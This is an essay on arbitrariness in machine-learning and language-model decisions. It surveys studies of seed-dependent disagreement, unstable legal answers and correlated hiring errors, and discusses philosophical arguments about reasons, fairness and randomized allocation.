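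The methods reduced this gap from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. By both measures they clearly succeeded, but two of them also changed how much a student's result depended on the seed. The ten versions' scores became more similar for half of the students and much further apart for the other half. In another test on student performance, the original models mostly agreed with one another. After a fairness correction, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

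Some fairness methods carry this risk, but not all do. A method called Leveraging reduced the gap on the ENEM data and still produced models that agreed on 90% of the students. A developer can't distinguish the two kinds of method using only accuracy and fairness scores. Long and colleagues prove that models can have exactly equal accuracy for every group and still disagree as much as their error rates allow.

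Researchers usually test fairness by measuring the gap between groups on a single model, but that gap can be due to chance in training. When Cooper and colleagues accounted for the variation between models, most standard benchmark datasets looked close to fair before anyone had applied a fairness method. A developer who corrects a single model may therefore add arbitrariness to remove a gap that another training run would not have shown.

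### The same complaint in different words

The main test in Priest's experiment used 1,000 consumer complaints and 72,000 rewrites of them in 36 styles. For each rewrite, a model chose no action, a remedy without money, or money. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 3.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 6.3% of the time with GPT-5-mini. The newer model wasn't more consistent, though the comparison isn't exact because each model judged its own set of rewrites.

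These percentages look small partly because few complaints received money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of the rewrites. If two versions of a complaint get different outcomes 3.8% of the time, then in 1.9% of pairs the first version wins money and the second doesn't. So a complainant whose wording won money would have lost it with another style about 22% of the time (1.9 divided by 8.6). For GPT-5-mini, which awarded money to 11.4% of rewrites, the same calculation gives about 28%.

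Some of the 3.8% may be variation between runs rather than an effect of the wording. When Priest later gave GPT-4o-mini identical texts again, it chose the same one of the three outcomes 97.2% of the time, even though its temperature was zero. Which of the two caused a refusal makes little difference to someone waiting for a refund.

Average differences between groups were much smaller. Complaints whose style suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer got slightly more generous treatment, but no group's rate of monetary awards differed from its counterpart's by more than half a percentage point. Group averages can stay close together while individual decisions vary, because a change of style that wins money for one complainant loses it for another. When a model rewrote every complaint in one plain style, GPT-4o-mini's education and social-status gaps shrank by about 90%.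 An auditor who checked only group averages would have seen a large improvement, but individual decisions did not become detectably more stable.

All three systems in the experiment responded far more strongly to facts than to style. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference between versions with stronger and weaker facts was 49 times the largest gap between styles. So the systems weren't deciding at random, and the instability arose in cases where the facts could support either answer.

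### Hard legal questions, asked twenty times

Legal disputes that divide judges could more plausibly be decided either way than most complaints could. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which one judge on a US federal appeals panel had dissented. They had a language model summarise each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and including the best arguments for both sides. They then asked each of three other models 20 times which party should win each case, using identical text and a temperature of zero.

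Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users couldn't lower, gave conflicting answers to 14 of the 50 questions it received. A question counted as unstable even if only one of the 20 answers differed from the rest, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a disproportionate share of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers. The percentages therefore overstate how often the answers were close to evenly split.

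Most of the instability was specific to one model. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, though that is about twice as many as one would expect if the models' instabilities were unrelated. Whether chance could decide a litigant's case therefore depends a good deal on which model someone picks. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. So a litigant could lose for respectable reasons when another run would have given equally respectable reasons for the opposite result.

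Greater stability did not make the models agree noticeably more often with the courts. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable, but it picked the party that had actually won only 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. *When Stability Fails* similarly found that language models sometimes produced consistent gene lists that shared no genes with the result of a standard statistical analysis.

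A change of answer can be justified if the model is responding to a better legal argument from one side. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026), who also use cases that divided appeal judges, point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme avoid this complication because they never changed the text.

Their models date from 2024, and other tests on more routine judgments have found much more consistent answers. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) had 12 language models grade the same material five times at zero temperature, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. GPT-4o was among the 12, so the difficulty of the questions probably matters as much as the model. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave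 repeated decision problems to 26 models from four companies and found that consistency varied substantially between them.

Some developers now offer decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) asked five of them the same 50 questions twice. Four made the same choices both times, and the fifth changed its choice on two questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had one such model, Jev, check answers against grading criteria five times. On one set of answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all of them where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. An ordinary language model that judged 82 items twice gave the same verdict on 71. The decision models' scores still moved a little between runs, but seldom enough to change a decision.

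### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The reported share of contested predictions varies widely with the method, even for a single dataset, so these figures do not show that appeals by language model are more arbitrary than parole decisions or that complaint handling is the safest use. The following results all come from versions of the COMPAS records.

| Share of people | What it counts | Models compared |
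|---|---|---|
| 10% | Conflicting predictions | 1,100 linear models (Marx and colleagues) |
| 44% | Conflicting predictions | All linear models within one percentage point of the best, searched by an optimiser (Marx and colleagues) |
| 48% | Conflicting predictions | 500 decision trees (Frohnapfel and colleagues) |
| 52% | Conflicting predictions | More than two million decision trees (Frohnapfel and colleagues) |
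| Nearly 25% | An almost even split | 101 random forests (Cooper and colleagues) |

Depending on the measure, correct figures for the same set of decisions can differ more than threefold. In the Catalan study, two randomly chosen models disagreed 9% of the time, but at least one of the 78 models differed from the others on about 30% of the people. GPT-4o-mini's decisions about money differed in 3.8% of pairs of rewrites, but for 14.6% of complaints, at least one of the 36 versions led to a different decision from the others.

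Extra runs, like extra models, can only add contested cases. Suppose a language model gives the less common answer to a question 5% of the time. Two runs will disagree about 10% of the time, but 20 runs will include at least one disagreement about 64% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's 20 runs would therefore reveal more unstable questions than two runs of the same model.

The studies also differ in how far a model's accuracy could fall below the best model's. Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed up to ten percentage points in their census experiment, Singh and Castillo mostly allowed one, and Cooper and colleagues set no limit. A wider margin doesn't always mean more disagreement between models. Agreement among the Catalan models stayed high when Singh and Castillo raised the limit to five points.

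The cases also differ in difficulty. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose disputes that had divided judges, while Priest used ordinary complaints, most of which called for no payment under any wording. Comparisons within one experiment are safer because the researchers can change the training data, wording or fairness method while keeping the cases and measure the same.

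## Can a correct decision still wrong someone?

Suppose a judge rules on whether 1,000 newspaper articles are lawful. The judge decides 900 cases correctly, on the law and the evidence, and secretly flips a coin for the rest. About 50 of the coin flips will give the legally correct answer, so the judge will be about 95% accurate. Gomez and colleagues compare a moderation model whose answers change with the random seed to a judge who sometimes flips coins. They argue that the wrong lies in the randomness, so it makes no difference whether the result is legally correct. By that reasoning, all 100 coin-flip rulings are faulty, whereas only about 50 would be if error were the only fault a ruling could have.

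Gomez and colleagues find three faults in a judge who decides by coin flip. The judge follows no rule, is not impartial, and hides the coin so that nobody can object to it. Only the first fault comes from chance itself. A fair coin is impartial, since it gives every article the same odds. Gomez and colleagues call the judge partial because the models they tested were less stable on posts about some social groups than on others. Secrecy is also separate from chance. If the judge flipped the coin in open court, the losing side would still have a complaint.

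Without the charges of partiality and secrecy, the argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who restricts a person's right must do so by applying a rule to that person's case, for reasons.
2. If a different random seed would have reversed the outcome, the outcome does not rest on a rule applied for reasons.
3. So a restriction that a different seed would have reversed violates the person's right.
4. Nothing in these steps depends on what the correct answer was, so the violation occurs even when the result is legally correct.

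The argument covers only restrictions. Under this argument, an author whose news report stayed up because the platform happened to use a favourable seed has no complaint, although that author ran the same risk as one whose report came down.

### Bare harm and moral harm

In *A Matter of Principle*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1985) asks whether people who have a right not to be convicted when innocent also have a right to the most accurate trial possible. Suppose juries of 25 would be slightly more accurate than juries of 12, but far more expensive. If everyone has a right to the most accurate trial, every court that uses 12 jurors acts unjustly. But if people have no procedural rights, a state can promise never to convict anyone it knows to be innocent and then run trials so cheap and careless that the promise gives innocent people little protection.

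Dworkin seeks a middle position by separating two kinds of harm. Bare harm is the pain, frustration or loss of liberty that a punishment causes, whether or not the person deserves it. Moral harm is the further injury of suffering an injustice, and a person can suffer it without ever knowing. If a community executes a sick old man for a treason he did not commit, the bare harm may be small, because he had little life left, but the moral harm is great. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation counts only the bare harm. Dworkin concludes that people have a right to procedures that give proper weight to the risk of moral harm, and a right to have the state weigh this risk consistently across procedures. One of his examples of a clear violation is a community that decides criminal cases by flipping a coin.

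Everyone who stands trial, including the guilty, has these rights, so a court can violate them and still reach the correct verdict. They also cover the author whose report stayed up. If the platform gave too little weight to the risk of removing lawful reports, it failed that author as well as the one whose report it removed.

But Dworkin's theory condemns the coin because it ignores the risk of error, and a coin is wrong half the time. A classifier with 93% accuracy is wrong 7% of the time, and his theory lets a society accept some errors to save money. It does rule out indifference to errors that would cost little to avoid. If a new rule of evidence would make trials even slightly more accurate at no cost, he argues, a court that rejects it gives almost no weight to the risk of injustice. The same test applies to a platform that could cheaply reduce wrongful removals by comparing several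 training runs but doesn't. All its users have a complaint, even those whose posts were classified correctly, but the complaint is still about accuracy.

Dworkin doesn't object to chance as such. He thinks it fair to abide by a coin toss that both parties reasonably agreed to. He also suspects that the number of jurors is largely an accident of history, yet he argues that cutting it from twelve to six in serious cases would violate the rights of the accused, because the law has provided that level of protection for so long. Defendants know how many jurors they will face, and the number doesn't pick out any of them to lose. The seed differs in both respects, though a defender of it might call it the same kind of accident.

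Dworkin imagines a state that punishes someone without trial for a crime they certainly committed. This seems unjust even though there was no risk of punishing an innocent person. Dworkin shares the intuition but leaves open what the moral harm could be. He suggests that it arises only when officials reach a conclusion that discredits the person morally. A finding that someone's post is abusive might qualify, but a refusal to lend to someone with a low income probably would not.

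### Dignity and reasons

The harm may be to a person's dignity. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) quotes the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw, who had objected to the view that due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure, serves only accuracy. In a 1981 article, Mashaw looked for a "dignitary" theory instead. He wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so denies their self-worth.

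The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe makes a similar claim, that respecting someone as a person requires consulting them about a decision and telling them the reasons for it. Dworkin replies that statements like this are conclusions and need an argument. If people merely dislike faceless decisions, their dislike is bare harm, which a cost-benefit calculation can include. Mashaw's appeal to self-worth raises the same difficulty unless the loss of self-worth is more than a feeling.

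A duty to give reasons addresses the problem of chance better than a right to take part, because a platform could let authors argue their case at length and then decide it with one run of an unstable model. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan derive the duty from respect for people's interests. They argue that when a decision matters enough, the decision maker has to justify its scheme to the people affected, even if those people could try another employer or lender.

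They also quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons from human deciders as a safeguard, because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. Nobody expects those reasons to describe accurately what went on in the decider's head. This is a good reply to the claim that machines need not give reasons because humans are black boxes as well. But a safeguard against error is no longer needed once the decision is correct, so only the argument from respect implies that a correct decision without reasons wrongs someone.

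A decision can wrong someone without treating them worse than anyone else. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, separates complaints about how defendants fare relative to each other from complaints that the state has failed to give a defendant what it owes every defendant. He asks readers to imagine that the COMPAS tool, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had shown no racial disparity. It might still be unjust to detain people for crimes they have not committed, or to use a score that they can hardly understand or challenge. The coin-flipping judge also fails to give defendants what they are all owed. The judge could flip the same fair coin for everybody, and each person would still lack a ruling based on reasons. The only person ever to stand trial would have the same complaint, so the argument doesn't depend on the principle that like cases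 deserve like treatment.

### If procedure exists to prevent errors

The legal economist Louis Kaplow assumes no such duty. In *Accuracy in Adjudication*, Kaplow (1998) analyses procedure as a trade-off between accuracy and cost, in which the benefit of greater accuracy varies greatly with the context and is sometimes zero. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, point out that when courts measure harm accurately, people who might cause harm have a reason to take the right amount of care. But if they could not have known how much harm they might do, accurate measurement can't affect their precautions, and to that extent it has no social value.

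Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue in *Fairness versus Welfare* that legal policies should depend only on their effects on people's welfare. On this view, fairness has no independent weight, so it isn't enough to object that victims deserve the right amount anyway. They also argue that legal rules based even partly on fairness tend to make people worse off. Their argument doesn't apply to concerns about the distribution of income.

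On this view, a decision that depends on the random seed is not bad in itself, since an equally accurate model would make just as many errors. The platform would need another reason to care, such as users' anger or their inability to plan.

Even so, somebody who cares only about errors should worry about evenly split cases. Suppose 50 of 100 models would remove a post and 50 would keep it. If there is a correct answer, half the models are wrong, so a model drawn at random has a 50% chance of being wrong about this post, however accurate it is on average. A platform that cites its 93% accuracy to defend the removal is using a figure that doesn't describe the case in dispute.

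Huq also judges procedures largely by the errors they produce, but still thinks that people might have a right to a decent procedure. An automated background check mistakenly flagged a woman named Catherine Taylor, and she lost federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into her case. For Huq, the error does not by itself show that the state wronged her, since criminal courts also accept some mistaken convictions when they convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt. What matters is whether the system that classified her was flawed. Gomez and colleagues, who hold that even a correct decision can wrong someone, also look for the wrong in the process, but they disagree with Huq about what makes a process bad.

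Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, partly because individual human review may add errors. Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* applies the idea to disputed grades. It argues that a grading algorithm's systematic failure is a better ground for a student's complaint than its misjudgment of one student.

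Many governments have endorsed the right to a human decision, which Huq rejects. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. Cox reports in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that the strongest current arguments for having humans decide concern explanation. Critics have reduced the other arguments to a case for a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

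Would a right to a well-calibrated decision protect anyone from the choice of seed? Statisticians call a model calibrated if its scores match the facts, so that 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 are toxic. Huq uses the word more broadly, but even perfect calibration leaves room for conflict. Suppose that a platform has 100 posts:

| Features of the post | Posts | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Swear word and a person's name | 30 | 30 |
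| Swear word only | 20 | 10 |
| Person's name only | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 |

One training run produces a model that detects only swear words. It scores the 50 posts that contain one at 0.8 and the other 50 at 0.2. It is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 50 posts with a swear word are toxic, as are 10 of the 50 without one. Another run produces a model that detects only names, and by symmetry it is also perfectly calibrated. Both models are 80% accurate, but they disagree about 40 posts. A model that used both features would be no more accurate, but it would score those 40 posts at 0.5, showing that the evidence about them is evenly balanced.

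Huq answers the charge that machines decide without reasons by arguing that the reasons come early, when designers choose the type of model, the features and the training data. On this view, the reasons guard against arbitrary action because designers settle them before any particular case arises. However, those reasons don't extend to the random seed. Huq also argues that states often act without giving reasons, as when an appeal court declines to hear a case, and that a state couldn't function if it had to justify everything.

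### Does a fragile decision lack reasons?

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "a different seed would have reversed the outcome" to "the outcome does not rest on reasons". A decision can rest on reasons and still be fragile, meaning that a small change with no bearing on the merits could reverse it. A student who fails an exam by one mark might have passed with another examiner, but the mark still reflects the answers. Similarly, the removed post scored 0.76 largely because of the words in it, and another seed would have lowered the score only to 0.74. A coin flip does not depend on the content at all. If someone swapped the disputed article for a soup recipe, the coin might still ban it, whereas a competent toxicity classifier would give the recipe a low score under any seed.

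A defender of the classifier has to show that it relies on features that matter under the platform's rule, because a model can respond to features of a case that are irrelevant to the decision. Narayanan describes tests of Retorio, a tool that assessed job applicants from videos. Its scores rose sharply when the testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. The scores depended on what was in the video, but a bookshelf isn't a reason to hire an applicant.

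If it does, the author's position is much like that of a litigant assigned at random to one of two competent judges. The first would rule for her and the second against her, and she gets the second. Her loss depends on chance, but the judge has listened to her arguments and given reasons that the law allows. In Dworkin's similar description of hard cases, competent lawyers disagree about what the law requires and the judge prefers one side's argument, but the decision is still about what the parties are entitled to. If the randomly assigned litigant received a reasoned decision, it is hard to see why the author did not.

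The comparison does less to justify the classifier when judges differ for bad reasons. Huq cites research on American federal courts after 2005, when judges gained more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines. A defendant could receive a sentence six months longer just because they were assigned a harsh judge. Huq regards the growing disparity as a failure, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider it a form of arbitrariness when deciders differ from one another, even if each is consistent. Random assignment is therefore easier to accept when judges disagree about a difficult point of law than when one is simply more severe.

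Courts can also explain that they assign judges by random draw to stop the parties and officials from picking the judge they want, but a random seed that no one has examined serves no such purpose.

| | Does the outcome depend on the merits? | What does chance select? | Is there a reason to use chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coin-flipping judge** | No | The outcome | No |
| **Random assignment to a competent judge** | Yes | The judge | Yes, to stop people choosing a favourable judge |
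| **Model from an unexamined seed** | Yes, if its features are relevant | The model | Nobody has considered one |

The developer can use part of the courts' defence. A developer who fixed the seed before any posts arrived cannot have picked it to hurt a particular author. That rules out favouritism, but it doesn't explain why a single draw should settle the matter. A second trial takes about as much work as the first and helps with only one case, whereas a second training run can serve as a check on every later post.

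The platform also can't fully explain the removal by pointing to the words that raised the score, because the model that would have kept the post was given the same words. Those words explain why the case was close, but not why the author lost. Written reasons may not help either, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that language models could produce arguments for opposite results in the same legal case without any unsound analysis.

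### The argument that survives

The argument, as Gomez and colleagues frame it, is too broad. If 95 of 100 models would remove a post, there is good reason to think that it breaks the rule, and the five contrary results do little to weaken that reason. A wide enough search will also find at least one model with a contrary result for a large share of cases. The inference from a decision's fragility to a lack of reasons for it is plausible only when the models split almost evenly.

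Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith that helps to explain why. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes it is blue now because it usually is. A friend walks past and believes it is blue because it looks blue to her. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner can put the mistake down to chance, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight, because her belief was supposed to depend on the screen's colour.

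A platform that defends a removal by citing its average accuracy is like the owner, while one that relies on what its model detected in the post is more like the friend. But suppose 100 friends with equally good eyesight walk past, and 50 report a blue screen and 50 a green one. One friend's report then gives no reason to believe either colour. Likewise, when equally accurate models split evenly over a post, one model's output gives no reason to remove it or to keep it.

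A narrower argument can therefore replace the original:

1. Anyone who restricts a person's right owes that person a reason that favours the restriction over the alternative, or else a reason for letting chance decide.
2. When equally accurate models split almost evenly over a case, the output of one of them gives almost no reason to favour either outcome.
3. A developer who never considered the choice among those models has no reason for letting it decide.
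4. So a restriction that rests only on such an output wrongs the person, even if it is correct.

The claim that people have a right to reasons is still the most disputed. Kaplow and Shavell would reject it, Dworkin is drawn to it but doesn't explain why, and Creel and Hellman doubt that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs anyone. The claim about evenly split models depends only on the arithmetic of the 50% error rate, so it requires no view about rights.

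A platform can avoid the wrong without making every training run agree. It could adopt a policy of leaving posts up when its models split evenly, on the ground that wrongly removing a post is worse than wrongly leaving one up. It could also have a person read the post and state which rule it breaks. Either way, the decision would no longer rest only on the choice of model.

The argument also applies only where the person has a right that the decision could restrict. Dworkin contrasts a decision to build a highway with a decision to stop someone's social security payments. Nobody has a right to have the government keep a highway out of a pleasant landscape, so an unwise route is bad policy but not an injustice to the people who live nearby. Claimants have a right to benefits that the legislature has granted them. Most applicants for a private loan have no right to the money, so their complaint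 has to rest on the broader duty that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan defend, which applies to any decision with high enough stakes.

The remedy a person can demand also depends on whether the decision was correct. If a post broke a legitimate rule, its author has no right to have it restored, but can ask the platform to decide the case again and give a reason for the result.

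## When is arbitrariness harmless, or even fairer?

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that private employers and lenders have no general duty to avoid arbitrary decisions. On their view, a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces does not wrong the people she ignores. The moral problem arises when many employers apply the same test.

### What a refused applicant could mean

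Suppose a lender's software turns down a woman's loan application, and she calls the refusal arbitrary. If she means that it was unpredictable, Creel and Hellman answer that she has no general right to a predictable lender. If she means that it followed no rule, they answer that software does follow rules.

More plausibly, she means that the lender had no good reason to refuse her. She then has to say whose interests the reason should serve. If she says the public's or her own, she assumes that the lender has a duty to look after those interests. That would need a separate argument, and even if the argument succeeded, the lender's fault would be neglecting those interests, whether or not the decision was arbitrary. Otherwise, the reason has to serve the lender's own aims, usually profit.

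On this reading, she would have to show that the lender chose a tool that, on the available evidence, was a poor way to make money. Showing that the lender misjudged her isn't enough, because every tool makes mistakes, and one that refuses some reliable borrowers may still earn more than any alternative. Her complaint would then be that the lender owed it to her to pursue profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. People should consider how their actions affect others, but this doesn't oblige them to serve their own interests well.

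A lender who refuses people because of their race wrongs them. But race sometimes correlates with traits that lenders care about, so discrimination can be profitable. The reason it is wrong therefore can't be that it is a bad way to make money.

The applicant might instead complain that the lender approved someone just like her. Creel and Hellman reply, following the legal scholar Peter Westen (1982), that people are alike or different only with respect to some purpose. Jane, a short woman, and Joe, a tall man, may be alike for a factory that needs skilled workers and different for a men's basketball team. If the factory's software picks Jane and passes over Joe, who is just as skilled, the complaint is again about inefficiency, because the factory has missed a good worker. If "treat like cases alike" only means applying the same rule to everyone, a fixed algorithm already does so. And if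 a tool wrongly rejects one applicant, consistency requires it to reject everyone like her too.

Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. An employer may wrong applicants if she promises to use certain criteria, or encourages people to rely on them, for instance by leading them to take a particular degree, and then uses others. The wrong in these cases is the broken promise or the misplaced reliance. Creel and Hellman doubt that reliance is always enough. An employer who learns from her interviews that she misunderstood the job, and hires someone with quite different qualities, does not seem to wrong the people she interviewed. Creel and Hellman also exempt criminal justice, where defendants have other rights that make arbitrariness matter. Their argument is therefore compatible with the claim that a platform or court that restricts someone's rights owes that person a reason.

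The argument is weaker when applied to a random seed than to a bad tool. A lender that trains several equally profitable models and uses the first one serves its aims as well as it can, so its decisions are not arbitrary in Creel and Hellman's sense. They accept that such a lender has no self-interested reason to prefer any one of the models. A refused applicant can agree that nobody owes her efficiency and still ask why her result should depend on a random seed.

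People can object to a bad tool because it harms them needlessly, even if efficiency is not their concern. A lender that refuses someone a loan to protect its profits has something to weigh against her loss, but if its tool does nothing for its profits, the refusal sets back her interests for no gain to anyone. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that high-stakes decisions must be justified, and that duty would cover this case.

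### When every employer makes the same mistake

An applicant whom one manager rejects over her shoelaces can try another company, but if all the companies use the same software, she faces the same test everywhere. This is systemic exclusion, and Creel and Hellman consider it a serious wrong. They don't defend that judgment at length, but they point out that several moral theories support it, including ones based on the value of autonomy and ones based on objections to social hierarchy. The exclusion is worse when the person loses more opportunities or more important ones.

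A rule with a good business reason can exclude people just as thoroughly as an arbitrary one. According to Creel and Hellman, exclusion on this scale needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and profit may be too weak a reason.

On this view, one arbitrary decision differs from many in how much harm it does. In a town with a single large employer, one arbitrary refusal can harm a person as much as an algorithm shared by many employers would elsewhere. By the same reasoning, that employer should have to justify the refusal.

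Employers that buy from the same company can end up with the same rule. More than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the screening firm HireVue when Creel and Hellman wrote. Separate developers can also arrive at similar rules by training on the same data. If the few Williams College graduates in a popular dataset happened to be poor employees, every model trained on it might learn to reject Williams graduates. Ganesh and colleagues note in their survey that developers also tend to adopt popular models and settings, which adds to the similarity.

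Creel and Hellman's example of equally good models has 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are qualified. One model accepts all the qualified applicants except Juan, and a second accepts all of them except Alice. Each makes one error in 1,000 decisions, which is an accuracy of 99.9% (the article prints 99.99%). A third model, which rejects Bob and Carmelita, is 99.8% accurate. These figures are high mainly because most applicants are unqualified, so even a model that rejected all 1,000 would be 99% accurate.

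Suppose 20 employers screen the same applicants. If all of them use the first model, Alice gets 20 interviews and Juan gets none. If each employer picks one of the first two models at random, Alice and Juan can each expect about ten interviews, and the chance that Juan gets none is about one in a million. Every employer still makes one error. The choice of model is equally arbitrary in both cases, but in the first it is made once for all 20 employers.

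### Measuring shared failure

An accuracy figure for each employer could not distinguish those two arrangements. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure that can, which they call outcome homogenization:

(share of people whom every decider fails) / (product of the deciders' separate failure rates).

A failure can be a wrong decision or any rejection, depending on what the researcher wants to study. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, 0.1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three, and the ratio is 1. If the employers all make the same errors, that share is 10% and the ratio is 100.

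The researchers tested whether sharing training data raises this ratio. Using US census records, they trained three models to predict whether a person had a job, how the person's income compared with the poverty line and whether the person had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people or each on different people from the same survey. Sharing data generally made the models more likely to fail the same individuals, here and on other datasets, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly the same in both arrangements.

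A ratio above 1 does not by itself show that sharing is the cause, because some people are hard to classify whatever data a model learns from. Comparing the two arrangements largely avoids this problem. The ratio stayed close to 1 when the researchers calculated it for racial groups instead of individuals, which shows why an audit of groups can miss systemic exclusion.

Sharing a large general-purpose model had less predictable effects. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The models built on CLIP, an image model trained on a huge collection from the web, failed the same people less often than models trained only on the celebrity photographs. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broader training kept these models from learning quirks of the smaller dataset.

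### Do different language models give applicants a second chance?

Employers can choose language models from many companies, but those models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

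The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated companies that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 companies picked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the companies used the same model, 75% would get none. Variety among models greatly reduces the share of applicants who get no interview, but much less than independent decisions would. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject.

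Training that makes models better at judging applicants can also make it more common for nearly all of them to reject the same person. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models a job advertisement and two invented applicants, and asked which one to interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later training that makes a model more useful as an assistant. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked the other person most of the time. The share of applicants excluded rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. If each model's preference had been an independent coin toss, the share would have been about 1%.

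Most of the rise seems to have come from the models agreeing more about who was better qualified. A decision that nine in ten models support depends little on which model an employer uses, so post-training made these decisions less arbitrary while excluding more people. Employers could defend much of this exclusion as a judgment of merit, but not all of it. Applicants whose graduation dates suggested they were over 40 were excluded 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for younger applicants with the same qualifications.

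Similar decisions across employers also have advantages that interview counts don't measure. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so half had to go without a job whatever software the companies used. When all the companies used one model, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better on average, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. A single model also reduced the benefit of sending many applications. Someone who applied for 30 jobs was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied for one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. Independent decisions therefore favour people who have time to send many applications.

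### Using chance on purpose

Creel and Hellman recommend breaking up the uniformity instead of removing every arbitrary feature from a model. They propose random classifier ensembles, an idea from Grgić-Hlača and other computer scientists. A company keeps several models that perform about equally well and picks one at random for each decision. Alice and Juan would then each have a chance with every employer, and whoever gets an interview has at least one good model's recommendation. A majority vote among the models would make each employer's decisions more consistent, but if every employer used the same vote, the same people would be rejected everywhere.

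In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that fairness can require chance even when there is only one decider. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's theory that a person has a claim to a good when fairness gives her some entitlement to it, for example because she needs or deserves it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either outright overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives both a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. He adds that if people with equal claims should get equal chances, someone with a slightly weaker claim should get some chance too. He therefore favours a lottery in which people with stronger claims get better odds.

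The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery can be very unfair when claims are very unequal. If one patient has a 99% chance of surviving with the kidney and another has a 1% chance, a weighted lottery would occasionally give it to the second patient. Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people with similar claims. With 1,000 applicants and 250 places, for instance, an organisation could give 125 places to the strongest applicants and draw lots for the other 125 among the next 250 people. In one of their simulations, a partial lottery like this led to a 2% drop in the expected quality of the people chosen. With more than two deciders, it also led to a drop of over 20% in the share of people whom every decider rejected.

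The lottery can also be limited to people on whom models disagree. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss unemployment records, aiming to help people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave places directly to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. They allocated the remaining places by lottery, weighting each person in proportion to the number of models that had ranked her that high. With random forests, the lottery decided about a third of the places. Of the people chosen, 64.1% had remained unemployed for a year, compared with 64.3% when places went to the people a model scored highest.

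That is a small sacrifice for giving a chance to people whom a single model would have rejected because of its training sample. But the benefit across a market depends on each employer drawing lots separately. If a software company drew lots once and sold the same results to every employer, the losers would be excluded everywhere.

### Why a right is different from a scarce job

A company with one opening and ten equally qualified applicants has to reject nine of them. Drawing lots treats their claims equally and doesn't increase the number rejected. An author whose lawful post a platform might remove isn't competing for a place, because the platform can leave the post up without taking down anyone else's. The platform owes the author a decision about whether the post breaks the rules, and a fair chance of a favourable answer doesn't meet that obligation.

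Broome's theory explains the difference by distinguishing claims from rights. What a person should receive because of a claim depends on the strength of other people's claims, whereas a right determines by itself what others must do. Jain and colleagues apply this to criminal justice. They think that randomising outcomes there would be unfair, because a court has to find out whether the accusation against each defendant is true, without comparing defendants.

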